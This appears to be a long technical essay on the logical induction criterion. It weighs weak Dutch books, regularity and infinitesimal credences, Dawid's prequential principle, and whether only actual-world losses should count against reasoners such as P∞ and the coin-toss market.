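The intuitive argument for the theorem has a gap, however the weak criterion is defined. When a second process confirms the ten heads, the trader collects $1,000, but only once. The reasoner can then change its prices so that the trader makes no further profit. Every version of the criterion allows a finite loss like this.

A simple method, again derived here, takes advantage of that. It prices coin tosses as fair and independent until the deductive process establishes its first sentence, then switches permanently to a universal logical inductor. If the process ever establishes a sentence, the method's prices differ from the inductor's on only finitely many days, so the method meets the original criterion. On the silent process, which never establishes a sentence, the method keeps the coin-toss reasoner's constant prices, which fail the original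 criterion.

The switching method is universal under any weak criterion that accepts every market the original accepts and also accepts the coin-toss reasoner on the silent process, but it is not universal under the original. The same construction works if the weak criterion instead accepts a different constant market on a different process, as long as a computer can calculate the prices. The method then uses that market and switches at the first departure from that process. Eisenstat and Demski's theorem therefore needs some assumption that Demski's comment leaves out, as he suspected it might. The construction does not refute the theorem, because nobody outside their discussions knows exactly what it says.

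One could assume that each trader's gains must stay below a single ceiling that holds for every process. Suppose the earlier trader, which bets on a longer run of heads each day, buys only while a run of n heads costs no more than about 1/2ⁿ dollars. If the process outputs nothing for n days and then outputs n heads, the trader is up by nearly n dollars in every remaining world. Since n can be any number, no single ceiling covers every process, and the switching method fails the requirement. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues meets it, because its limit on a trader's gains depends on the trader's place in the list and how much the trader risks, and is the same for every process. Nobody has published a proof that the weak and original criteria coincide for universal methods under this assumption.

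A write-up would have to define the weak criterion and name at least one constant market that it accepts. It would also have to specify which deductive processes a universal method must handle, and state and defend the assumption that excludes a method that switches. Demski argues that the difference between the criteria can be ignored because people want reasoners who can cope with any evidence. But the switching method already meets the original criterion on every deductive process except the one that provides no evidence.

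## Whether a merely possible loss is a mark of irrationality

If a deductive process never establishes anything, it never settles a bet, so any loss that counts against a reasoner remains merely possible. Philosophers have disagreed since 1955 about whether a merely possible loss can show that someone is irrational. Much of what they say applies to the gain clause, though the clause differs from the rule they were debating.

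### Bets that can lose but cannot win

Ordinary coherence forbids only prices that guarantee a loss, such as 51 cents each for one-dollar bets on a sentence and its negation. Suppose instead that someone prices a one-dollar bet on rain tomorrow at a dollar and a bet against rain at nothing. These prices obey the axioms of probability, so no set of bets guarantees a loss. But this person considers it fair to pay a dollar for a bet that returns the dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, so they could lose money but could not gain any.

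A *weak Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses in some possible world and gains in none. *Strict coherence* requires that no set of bets an agent finds acceptable be a weak Dutch book. This requirement amounts to *regularity*, the rule that nothing possible may have probability 0. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) traces it to papers that John Kemeny and Abner Shimony published in 1955.

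Sometimes no single price is 0, but the prices together imply a price of 0 for another bet. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) considers a person who is as confident of rain tomorrow as of both rain and heat. Suppose both credences are one half. The person will sell a £10 bet on rain for £5 and buy a £10 bet on rain and heat for £5. They break even if the day is dry or if it is rainy and hot. They lose £10 if it is rainy and cool, and they cannot gain in any weather.

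The post sketches a proof that such bets always exist if the prices force some possible world to have probability 0. The proof represents each world as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every sentence that is true in it. Coherent prices are weighted averages of these lists, with the worlds' probabilities as weights, so they lie within a solid figure whose corners are the worlds. If some world must have probability 0, the prices lie on a face of the figure that doesn't include that world. Stakes at right angles to that face then break even in the worlds on it and lose in all the others.

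Conversely, if every world has positive probability, fair bets that lose in one world must gain in another, because their expected payoff is zero.

The same reasoning applies to people who forget what day it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes on Monday if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, without remembering Monday. Suppose she is certain of tails whenever she wakes, so each time she will pay a dollar for a bet that returns a dollar on tails. She then breaks even on tails and loses a dollar on heads.

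To avoid every weak Dutch book, she must be able to derive her probabilities from positive weights, one for each world in which she wakes. Among moments she cannot tell apart, the probability of each must be proportional to the weight of its world. This assumes finitely many worlds and that she judges each bet by what accepting it would cause. Motzkin's transposition theorem, a result about linear inequalities, implies that either such weights or a weak Dutch book exists, but not both.

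With finitely many worlds, strict coherence is therefore always achievable. A person only has to give each world some probability.

### Why zero might be a mistake

The betting argument for strict coherence is that refusing a bet one cannot win is never worse than accepting it, and is sometimes better.

Easwaran replies that a person with a credence of 0 doesn't have to accept the bet. He keeps the rule that a bet is favourable if its price is better than their credence implies, but drops the rule that a bet at exactly that price is fair. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0 can refuse to sell a bet on rain for nothing, because they can see that they might lose and can't gain.

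The classical Dutch book argument still works if the agent accepts only bets that look favourable, not merely fair, because a bookmaker who is sure of a profit can give up a little of it to make every bet look favourable. The bookmaker can't do this in a weak Dutch book because there is no sure profit to give up.

Catonini and Lanzani use a similar rule in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, where the agent refuses any bet with an expected value of zero. They count bets that never pay and sometimes lose as a Dutch book. An agent who follows this rule with one coherent set of prices is safe from these weak Dutch books, even if some of the prices are 0, because the bets the agent accepts have a positive expected value and so must pay in some world.

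Two other arguments for regularity concern learning. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both gave versions of them in 1980. A reasoner who updates by conditioning replaces P(A) with P(A and B)/P(B) on learning B. If P(B) is 0, the fraction is undefined, so the reasoner cannot learn B. If P(A) is 0, the fraction is 0 whenever it is defined, so no evidence can persuade the reasoner of A.

Easwaran rejects defining the conditional probability of A given B as the fraction P(A and B)/P(B). Karl Popper and others treated conditional probability as basic, so that it can have a value even when P(B) is 0. Suppose a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a board. The probability that it lands on the vertical centre line is 0, and so is the probability that it lands on the upper half of that line. But someone who learns that it hit the line can reasonably give the upper half a probability of 1/2.

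Learning something that had probability 0 can therefore raise another probability from 0. If such evidence can never arrive, Easwaran argues, the person isn't stubborn, because they aren't ignoring anything they could learn.

The possibility of pricing conditional bets separately weakens one part of the case for the logical induction criterion. Non-dogmatism lets a logical inductor adopt any unrefuted sentence as a new axiom, because conditioning on a sentence means dividing by its probability, which stays positive in the limit. But a reasoner could instead post separate prices for conditional bets, which the bookmaker cancels and refunds if the condition turns out false. It could then give a sentence probability 0 and still have sensible opinions about what would follow if the sentence were true.

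The stubborn method from the previous section avoids the charge in a different way. Its price for the consistency of arithmetic falls to 0, but the method raises that price as soon as the deductive process proves the sentence, so it is dogmatic only until a proof contradicts it.

### More worlds than positive probabilities

The main objection to strict coherence concerns infinite cases. At most 100 worlds can each have a probability of at least 1/100, at most 1,000 can each have at least 1/1,000, and so on, so all the worlds with positive probability fit in a single list. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails. Whatever probabilities a person chooses, most sequences must get 0.

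If a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, every sequence of results has probability 0. For every toss to land heads, the first n tosses must land heads, so the probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and no positive real number is that small. Yet nothing in the set-up makes this sequence less possible than any other.

Lewis and Skyrms proposed using *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, to preserve regularity. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to add such numbers to the reals while keeping the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

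Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't help with the coin. Easwaran sets out his argument with two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever. The first coin starts at second 1 and the second coin at second 2. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin differs only in when it starts, so its probability of always landing heads should also be x. From second 2 onwards, the first coin's tosses match the second coin's moment for moment, so the probability that those tosses all land heads should be x too. But for the first coin always to land heads, it must land heads at second 1 and then at every later second. Therefore

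x = ½ · x,

and x must be 0. The calculation uses only ordinary arithmetic, so it holds for infinitesimals as well.

A defender of infinitesimals has to deny one of the equalities. Ruth Weintraub does so in a 2008 reply, holding that the second coin is more likely than the first to land heads forever. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues that Williamson's argument is mistaken. In his corrected version, regularity survives, but a principle about shifting the starting point of a series of independent tosses fails. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, returns to the premise that events with the same structure must be equally probable. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) develop a full theory of infinitesimal probabilities that keeps regularity, and answer Williamson and other critics.

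Those replies keep regularity consistent, but they require a person to say that the time at which a coin starts matters, although nothing about the coins or the tosses explains the difference.

Easwaran also argues that Robinson's infinitesimals cannot supply the probability of endless heads. Robinson's system contains infinitely large whole numbers N, and a run of N heads would have the infinitesimal probability 1/2ᴺ. That run includes every toss numbered by an ordinary whole number, so heads on all of those tosses must be at least as probable. But for any infinitesimal, some infinitely large N makes 1/2ᴺ larger. So every infinitesimal is too small to be the probability of endless heads, and every positive real number is too large. According to Easwaran, this happens because Robinson's system cannot single out the ordinary whole numbers as a set, so it cannot be used to calculate the probability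 of an event that depends on exactly those tosses.

His own solution is to accept a probability of 0 and distinguish the unlikely from the impossible in another way. One can say that A is more likely than B if A has a higher probability, or if A includes every possibility that B does and at least one more. Endless heads is then more likely than a contradiction, although both have probability 0.

De Finetti suggested something similar, as has Alan Hajek, who considers strict coherence untenable. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to all three proposals. They rank possible events above impossible ones, as they should, but he argues that they get another comparison wrong. The counterexample is a problem for this way of ranking events, but it does not provide a way to assign positive real probabilities to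 uncountably many worlds.

### How the gain clause differs

The logical induction criterion avoids part of this difficulty because traders buy sentences, of which there are only countably many. Every sentence consistent with what the deductive process establishes can therefore have a positive price. The coin-toss reasoner does this. It gives a positive price to every possible description of finitely many tosses, so no finite set of bets at those prices is a weak Dutch book. The reasoner is strictly coherent in this sense, but it fails the criterion.

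Strict coherence also applies to each day's prices separately, while the logical induction criterion applies to the whole sequence. Suppose a reasoner halves its price for an undecided sentence every day, starting at 50 cents. The price is never 0, so the reasoner never violates strict coherence, but it does violate the gain clause, because a trader can keep buying shares at ever lower prices. A universal inductor that priced the same sentence at 0 for the first hundred days and then returned to its usual prices would violate strict coherence on each of those days but still meet the criterion.

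The gain clause therefore resembles strict coherence spread over time, except that it rules out a series of bets that risks an unlimited loss for a limited gain, rather than a single bet that can lose but can't win. The reasoner with the halving price collects up to a dollar from the trader and keeps it if the sentence is false, in which case it does better than if it had refused to trade. So one can object only that it takes too large a risk for a dollar, not that it takes a risk for nothing.

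Easwaran's defence of a credence of 0 gives no protection here. Suppose a reasoner gives an undecided sentence probability 0 and refuses to give away shares in it, but still regards any positive price as favourable. On day n, a trader can offer 1/2ⁿ dollars for 2ⁿ shares. The reasoner accepts every day and collects less than a dollar in total, while the amount it would owe if the sentence were true grows without limit.

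Infinitesimal credences fail for the same reason. Easwaran points out that money comes only in real amounts, so any positive price exceeds an infinitesimal credence.

For a constant market that prices coin tosses, the clause faces the same obstacle as regularity. If the market gives a sequence probability 0, the resale trader from Diffractor's proof gains without limit in the world where that sequence occurs. To prevent this, the market would have to give every sequence a positive probability, which Cantor's result rules out.

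The original criterion is stricter still, because it lets a trader combine gains from different worlds. It requires the probability of every open world to be above some fixed positive number. Infinitely many worlds cannot all meet this requirement, because their probabilities add up to 1, so a coherent constant market can satisfy it only if finitely many worlds remain open.

A logical inductor passes because its prices change over time, but its limit beliefs also assign probability 0 to all but countably many of those sequences. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee every world the positive probability that a defender of regularity wants.

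The logical induction criterion does secure a more realistic form of open-mindedness. By uniform non-dogmatism, the limit beliefs, P∞, give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. There are only countably many programs, so one can give the first theory a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on without the total exceeding 1. A reasoner who simply holds P∞ therefore keeps an open mind from the first day about everything anyone could state.

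*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* objects that the criterion's requirements also cover worlds that nobody can state. A person could reasonably require positive probability for every theory that a program can list and require nothing more for the rest. That standard would reject the reasoner who is certain of inconsistency but accept P∞.

### Certainty about an open question

The two sides come closest to agreeing about a reasoner who is certain that an undecided sentence is false. A defender of strict coherence calls this certainty irrational because the sentence might be true. Easwaran allows a credence of 0 in something possible, but in his examples, such as hitting an exact point on a dartboard or getting one particular infinite sequence of coin tosses, every positive credence would clearly be too high. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is different because it is a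 single yes-or-no question, and a reasoner can give both answers positive probability.

So one can reject regularity as a general rule and still think that this reasoner has made a mistake. Proving the mistake with a betting argument is harder. Williamson illustrated the difficulty with someone who is certain of a proposition and should therefore agree, for a penny, to be tortured if it is false. Easwaran answers that, by the same argument, any credence close enough to certainty would also be irrational. Someone who gives a sentence a probability of one in a billion expects to pay out a tenth of a cent on a bet that pays a million dollars if the sentence is true, so they too should sell that bet for a cent.

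The gain clause, which says that a trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unbounded, answers this objection for bets on a single sentence. If the price stays fixed at one in a billion, a trader who risks a dollar can gain at most about a billion dollars. If the price falls toward 0, the possible gain has no limit. Unlike Williamson's example, the clause therefore distinguishes certainty from near-certainty.

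But a reasoner who is certain doesn't consider the sentence an open question. Easwaran's statement of regularity concerns the possibilities that a person has not ruled out, so someone who has ruled out the consistency of arithmetic satisfies it. Criticising them requires a further principle about which possibilities they ought to leave open. The logical induction criterion has one, which is that whatever the deductive process has not refuted counts as open.

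According to *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, whether a person is open to a Dutch book depends on what a "guaranteed" loss means. It may mean a loss in every metaphysically possible world, in every world the person cannot rule out, or even in some impossible worlds. George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same man, and anyone who doubts this is open to a Dutch book on the first reading but not on the second. The paper concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality, because each way of choosing or combining the readings has problems.

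The conclusion is stronger than this dispute requires, but the example applies directly to the dispute. Treating unrefuted sentences as open is sensible for a reasoner who has no other source of knowledge. For P∞, which is right about every theorem, it means a false sum of ones counts as possible until the deductive process reaches it. Easwaran's definition of regularity allows a price of 0 for that sum, but the gain clause counts against it.

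### Ever cheaper descriptions

The other excluded behaviour is holding fixed beliefs that set lower and lower prices on longer and longer descriptions of a world. The case for excluding this is weaker, because the prices of the 2ᵐ possible results of m coin tosses add up to one dollar, so some of them must be low whatever the reasoner thinks about the coin.

The trader described earlier buys one share of "the first k tosses all land heads" on each day k. The coin-toss reasoner collects a dollar in total and owes one dollar for every head before the first tail. On average it owes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is also a dollar. The chance that it will owe $20 or more is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. It is like an insurer who collects the right premium for a rare and expensive claim. The claim has no upper limit, but larger amounts are correspondingly less likely.

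The reasoner could even charge 10% more for every share. It would then take in $1.10 and expect to pay out $1. The trader's risk would rise to $1.10, but its gains in the all-heads world would still have no limit. The trader would therefore meet the standard for exploitation, bounded risk and unlimited gain, even though the reasoner expected to profit from every trade.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a close parallel from outside the theory of logical induction. In 1999, Vann McGee proved that a person whose probabilities are not concentrated on finitely many possibilities can face an infinite series of bets, each with a positive expected value, that together guarantee a loss. The result assumes no limit on how much the person can value an outcome. This guaranteed loss is worse than anything Diffractor's trader inflicts on a constant market. Yet McGee took it to be reasonable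 to spread probabilities over infinitely many possibilities, and questioned the rule that one should accept every bet with a positive expected value.

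## Whether only losses in the actual world should count

A more direct defence of the coin-toss reasoner and of P∞ is that only one world is actual. If a betting strategy would ruin a reasoner only in worlds that do not exist, the reasoner has no reason to mind. On this view, the gain clause should count a trader's winnings only in the actual world.

Nobody seems to have explicitly defended the view that only losses in the actual world should count in logical induction. Diffractor comes closest in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, where he doubts that a reasoner must guard against worlds that are "impossible to name". But that proposal still counts losses in every world a program can describe, not just the actual one.

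### Hypothetical worlds and hypothetical bettors

The actual-world view is different from the complaint that nobody is really betting, though the two are easy to confuse. In the comments on *Dutch books and decision theory*, an introductory forum post, one reader objects that no rational person would make the wagers in a Dutch book argument, because they have zero expected gain and presumably cost something to arrange. Another suggests asking instead which side a person would take if forced to take one.

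That exchange is about whether the bettor is real, which is a separate question from whether the world in which the bets lose is the actual one. If an insurer sells flood cover without keeping any reserves and the year stays dry, the customers are real and only the flood is hypothetical. If a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 70% of days, the rain is real even if nobody bets on the forecasts. Anyone can still calculate what a bettor would have won from them, and a large sum is evidence that the forecasts were poor.

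The traders in logical induction are formulas, so the bettors are always hypothetical. Anyone who dismisses hypothetical bettors has to give up the whole criterion, including its arguments for convergence and calibration. The view that only losses in the actual world count therefore needs hypothetical bettors. It can keep both arguments while dismissing hypothetical worlds, because the traders in those arguments profit whichever plausible world is actual, or profit once proofs have settled their bets.

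### Judging forecasts by what happened

The best precedent for this view is the *prequential principle* (from "predictive" and "sequential"), which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in the 1980s. It holds that an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts they made and the outcomes that actually followed. Two people who made the same weather forecasts and saw the same weather should get the same score, even if one used a physical model and the other guessed, and even if their forecasts would have differed had the weather been different.

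Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on tests of this kind, which they set out in their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*. In their *game-theoretic probability*, three players meet every day. Forecaster announces a price pₙ for a share that pays a dollar if it rains. Skeptic buys sₙ shares, or sells them if sₙ is negative. Reality then reveals the outcome xₙ, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Skeptic's capital changes to

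Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(xₙ − pₙ).

Skeptic starts with one dollar of capital and may never make a bet that could push it below zero. The richer Skeptic becomes, the stronger the evidence against Forecaster.

Suppose Skeptic bets against the forecaster who always says 50%, staking 40% of the current capital on rain each day. Each wet day multiplies the capital by 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.6. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the initial dollar has grown to 1.4⁷⁰ · 0.6³⁰ dollars, or about $3,700. The calculation uses only the forecasts and the weather.

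Shafer and Vovk's game treats gains and losses differently. Skeptic's winnings count only on the outcomes Reality reveals, but the rule against bankruptcy covers every outcome Reality could have revealed. Without that rule, Skeptic could borrow without limit, double the stake after each loss, and make money even from a good forecaster. So the precedent supports limiting the gain clause, but not the risk clause, to the actual world.

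The same theory produced a forerunner of the logical induction algorithm. In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer described *defensive forecasting*, in which Forecaster knows Skeptic's rule for the day before setting a price. Suppose the rule is a continuous function s(p) of that price. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster sets the price at 1, and the shares cannot pay more than they cost. If Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster sets it at 0, and Skeptic receives nothing for the shares. Otherwise s(p) is zero at some price, and Forecaster chooses that price. In all three cases, Skeptic's capital cannot rise, whatever the weather. If Skeptic's rule would profit from badly calibrated forecasts, this method produces calibrated ones.

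The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues prices many sentences at once, so it needs Brouwer's theorem to find the prices. Pricing a single sentence would not require the theorem. The idea came by a different route, according to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, where Garrabrant credits Jessica Taylor with first pointing out that they could use continuity, as researchers already did with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

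Weather forecasts can always be checked against the weather that follows. One participant in the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, who cares more about forecasting than about formal logic, applies the criterion to sequences of observations and calls this "dominant forecasting". Each observation settles some bets. In arithmetic, no outcome ever arrives for an undecided sentence, so Dawid's principle can't be used to score beliefs about it.

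The logical induction criterion partly follows the principle. It depends on the prices a reasoner actually posted and the proofs that actually arrived, and uses other worlds only to value shares that no proof has settled. Demski's universal criterion departs further from the principle because it also depends on what prices a method would have posted if the deductive process had been different. So a critic who appeals to Dawid against the gain clause cannot also accept Demski's reply that only universal methods matter.

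### Not knowing which world is actual

The main objection to the actual-world view is that a reasoner cannot follow it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a limited reasoner cannot even tell which worlds are consistent with its theory. It can do little more than check a finite part of a world against a finite set of sentences. If it cannot reliably exclude the impossible worlds, it certainly cannot pick out the actual one, so it cannot act on an instruction to avoid unlimited losses there.

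One could reply that Dawid's principle is meant for grading forecasts after the event, and that a grade does not have to be advice. This is a fair reply for weather forecasts, where a bad record is worth knowing about whatever caused it. But calling a reasoner irrational implies that it should have done something different with the information it had. The insurer without reserves was reckless even if no flood came, and going bankrupt in an exceptional year does not show that an insurer was careless.

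A compromise is to score a reasoner on its results in the actual world, but require a method that would score well whichever world turned out to be actual. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018), a philosophical study of whether any method can predict well in all cases, distinguishes two such requirements. A method is *universally reliable* if, whatever mechanism produces the data, it does not do much worse than someone who knew the mechanism. It is *universally optimal* if, whatever the data turn out to be, it does not do much worse than any other prediction method.

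Applied to logical induction, the compromise requires that no efficient trader with bounded risk can gain without limit in any single world the deductive process leaves open. This is only slightly weaker than the original criterion, which also lets a trader combine gains from different worlds. P∞ still fails, because Diffractor's trader makes unlimited gains against it in a single world. A critic can object that the compromise is too demanding, since no fixed coherent prices can meet it if infinitely many independent questions stay open. But that is an objection to covering so many worlds, and it gives no reason to treat the actual world as special.

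Paying only on actual outcomes also causes a practical problem, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes for agents that use market prices to choose their actions. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and consults bets on what it would receive from each choice. The market cancels any bet about a choice the agent doesn't make. A wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 note would bring nothing, and drives the price down far enough that the agent takes the $5. The market then cancels the trader's bet, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

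The trader's claim is false, but nothing that happens in the actual world shows that it is false. One attempted remedy makes the agent take every available action with a small probability, so that it gathers data about choices it would normally avoid. The agent actually loses $5 a round because of a mistaken belief about a hypothetical event, so even someone who cares only about actual money has reason to care whether such beliefs are accurate.

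### Limiting the risk clause to the actual world

The remaining results are derived here from the definitions. They concern arithmetic, and take the actual world to be the one in which a sentence is true exactly when it is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They assume that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, and that undecided sentences of arithmetic are true or false. Most mathematicians accept the second assumption for arithmetic, but its counterpart in set theory is controversial. If the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms do not settle, has no truth value, then the actual-world version does not determine whether bets on it win or lose.

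Suppose first that both clauses count only the actual world. Let S be a sentence that is true but undecided, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and let the reasoner price it at 50 cents every day. A trader buys one share a day. Under the original criterion, this trader does not exploit the reasoner, because its losses grow without bound in the worlds where S is false. But in the actual world it is up by n/2 dollars after n days and is never down, so it exploits the reasoner when only that world counts.

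The trouble is not confined to a price of 50 cents. If Pᵢ(S) is the price on day i, the trader's net worth in the actual world after n days is

(1 − P₁(S)) + (1 − P₂(S)) + … + (1 − Pₙ(S)).

This sum stays bounded only if the price approaches a dollar. If S is false, a trader who sells a share every day exploits any reasoner whose price for S does not approach zero. So the reasoner avoids exploitation only if its prices converge to the truth about every sentence of arithmetic, including those that no proof will ever settle. This tests whether the reasoner is right, but a reasoner can be wrong about an undecided sentence without having reasoned badly.

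No computer could pass this test. If a computable market's prices converged to the truth, a program could run the market and answer "true" whenever a sentence cost more than 50 cents. It might revise an answer several times, but it would eventually settle on the right one. No program can do this for every question of arithmetic. For example, no program can eventually settle on the right answer to every question about whether a given program halts on all inputs.

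P∞ also fails, because it gives every undecided sentence a price strictly between 0 and 1. A trader can therefore make a steady profit by buying a true undecided sentence or selling a false one every day. Limiting both clauses to the actual world makes the test harder to pass for the beliefs that the change was meant to excuse.

### Limiting only the gain clause

The risk clause must therefore cover every plausible world, as it does in Shafer and Vovk's game. Suppose only the gain clause is limited to the actual world. A trader who buys S every day at 50 cents then no longer exploits anyone, because it could lose without limit if S were false. Every logical inductor satisfies this version of the criterion, because the change removes some ways of being exploited and adds none.

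P∞ still fails. To see why, list all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and for each m let δₘ be the true description of the first m. For example, if φ₁ is true, φ₂ is false and φ₃ is true, then δ₃ is "φ₁ and not φ₂ and φ₃". These descriptions form one path down a tree like Diffractor's.

As m grows, the price of δₘ under P∞ never rises. Suppose it always stayed above some positive number, and let a be its limit. From some level on, the price of δₘ would be less than 1.5a. The price of its true continuation would still be at least a, so the price of its false continuation would be less than 0.5a. Anyone could then answer each later question correctly by choosing the continuation with the higher price, and so could work out every truth of arithmetic from the prices of P∞.

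A computer cannot calculate P∞ exactly, but it can approximate each price by running a logical inductor for longer and longer. No computable function tells you how long to run it to get within a given distance of the final price, a point made in the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. But the approximations do eventually get that close. If the price of δₘ did not tend to 0, a program allowed to revise its answers could therefore follow the higher-priced continuations and settle on every truth of arithmetic. We have just seen that no program can do this. More generally, Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, whereas a formula can always define the answers that such a program settles on. The price of δₘ must therefore tend to 0.

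Each day, Diffractor's trader sells its holding and puts the same dollar into the next sentence in the tree, and it reaches δₘ once on every level. If δₘ costs a tenth of a cent by then, the dollar buys 1,000 shares, and the trader is up by $999 in the actual world. The limit on how many shares it may buy grows fast enough not to interfere in the long run. The price is even lower on later levels, so the gains have no upper bound. The trader is never down by more than a dollar in any world. It therefore exploits P∞ even if only its gains in the actual world count.

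The peaks may take a very long time to grow. Many sentences on the list are theorems or contradictions. P∞ assigns probability 1 to the theorems and 0 to the contradictions, so they do not lower the probability of the true description. That probability falls only because the list also contains undecided sentences, and P∞ assigns intermediate probabilities to enough of them.

This result also weakens Diffractor's suggestion that a reasoner need not guard against losses in worlds that no program can list. One such world is true arithmetic, where every sentence has the truth value it has for the ordinary whole numbers. We can describe that world in English, but no program can list its true sentences. A criterion that ignored every unlistable world would therefore ignore the actual one. Diffractor could accept that consequence, but could not justify it by saying that only actual losses matter.

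The verdict on P∞ can change if the open questions are about coin tosses instead of arithmetic. Suppose the language describes only an endless series of tosses, and the deductive process never reports any of them. If every toss lands heads, P∞ passes, because uniform non-dogmatism keeps the price of "the first n tosses all land heads" above one fixed positive number, however large n is. If the results come from a fair coin, then with probability 1 the price of the true first n results falls to 0 as n grows, and P∞ fails. The reasoner has the same beliefs and evidence in both cases, and will never get evidence that distinguishes them.

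The same dependence on luck appears with dogmatic reasoners. The stubborn method described earlier conditions a logical inductor on the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and abandons the claim only if a proof refutes it. A second stubborn method could condition on consistency in the same way. Neither method has a proof of its claim, and the process never settles the question. Under the first method, the price of consistency falls to 0, so a trader who buys another share each time the price halves makes unlimited gains in the actual world.

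The believer in consistency passes for much the same reason that the first method passed the guaranteed-gain version. The actual world stays plausible when consistency is added as an axiom, so by the theorem on conditioning, no trader can make unlimited gains in the actual world with bounded risk. Both dogmatists became certain without evidence and both fail the original criterion, but only one fails the actual-world version.

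### Three meanings of an actual loss

It is still odd to say that P∞ has lost money to Diffractor's trader, because the trader never shows a profit at market prices or collects one from a proof. Whether P∞ has actually lost money depends on how we define an actual loss.

If gains and losses depend on which sentences are true in the actual world, a share in a true sentence is worth a dollar even if nobody can ever prove it. The trader's peaks are then real gains, so P∞ fails. The coin-toss reasoner also fails, because the same trader has unlimited peaks in every world when it trades against fair-coin prices.

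One could also require the gains to last, and then at least Diffractor's trader would not count against P∞. Other traders might still succeed, because the prices of P∞ reveal facts that no program can work out. Take the claim that a certain program never halts. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it with a proof that traces the program's steps until it halts, so P∞ prices the claim at 0. If it is true, Peano arithmetic cannot refute it, so non-dogmatism keeps its price above 0. A trader could therefore use the prices to find true claims of this kind and buy those that cost less than a dollar. If the price of the conjunction of the first n such claims tends to 0 as n grows, the trader can make unlimited gains and keep them. If that price stays above some positive number, the trader's gains from these claims are bounded, and the argument does not settle whether some other trader could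 make unlimited gains that last.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market maker who must pay a dollar per share in a sentence if and when the deductive process proves it. If only such payments count, P∞ is safe from exploitation. It already prices every theorem at a dollar and every refutable sentence at zero, so a proof never changes the value of a share in either.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the picture incomplete because a trader can profit from sentences that never pay out, as in the earlier example of two unprovable sentences, at least one of which must be true. A market maker who paid only on individual proofs could sell such a pair for a total of 50 cents forever. Keeping the prices of undecided sentences coherent under this reading requires counting whatever the proofs guarantee about a trader's whole portfolio, which makes it the guaranteed-gain version.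 P∞ passes that too, because its prices are coherent and never change.

If gains must be **realised by resale**, a gain counts once the trader has sold its shares for more than it paid. No trader can do this against a constant market, so P∞ and the coin-toss reasoner both pass. But so does a reasoner who prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, because a trader who buys shares at that price can only resell them for 50 cents each. Resale does matter when prices move, as in the proof that a logical inductor's prices converge. As a complete account of actual loss, though, it is too lenient, and it becomes reasonable only if payments guaranteed by proof also count.

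The table gives the verdicts for beliefs about arithmetic, except in the coin-toss reasoner's column. The risk clause covers all plausible worlds throughout.

| What makes a gain actual | P∞ held from the first day | Coin-toss reasoner | Reasoner certain that arithmetic is inconsistent | "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences are true in the actual world | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
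| Proofs guarantee the gain | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The trader resells at a profit | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The reading based on proof fits Dawid's principle best, because a proof is the closest thing in mathematics to an observed outcome. It is also the only one of the three that both permits P∞ and rejects the reasoner who ignores a theorem. Its drawback is that a reasoner can be certain that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, when it is consistent, and never suffer an actual loss. Anyone who uses a betting argument to criticise that certainty has to count money that nobody will ever collect.

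## Whether a long-run betting test can be the standard at all

The objections so far are that the criterion rules out too much. Another objection is that it rules out too little, because it concerns only the long run, while a reasoner has to hold beliefs and act on them now.

### A million bad days

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 and "1 + 1 = 3" at $1 for its first million days, then switches permanently to a logical inductor's prices. A trader who takes one free share of the true sentence each day is a million dollars ahead at the switch but makes no further profit this way. Because that gain is finite, the reasoner meets the logical induction criterion.

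This is an instance of the theorem, used earlier, that changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether they meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor whose probabilities somebody sets to 0 on the 23rd day. They use it to show that logical inductors break Cromwell's rule, under which a reasoner should assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to what is logically settled. An inductor may be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, as long as it recovers.

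The reason is easiest to see when each day's prices form a finite list, as they do in the algorithm, which prices all but finitely many sentences at 0 each day. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A second trader can store the altered prices in a table, place no orders on the altered days, and on every other day place the orders the first trader would have placed. Their net worths differ only by the value of the first trader's finitely many orders on the altered days, so the second trader exploits the unaltered market.

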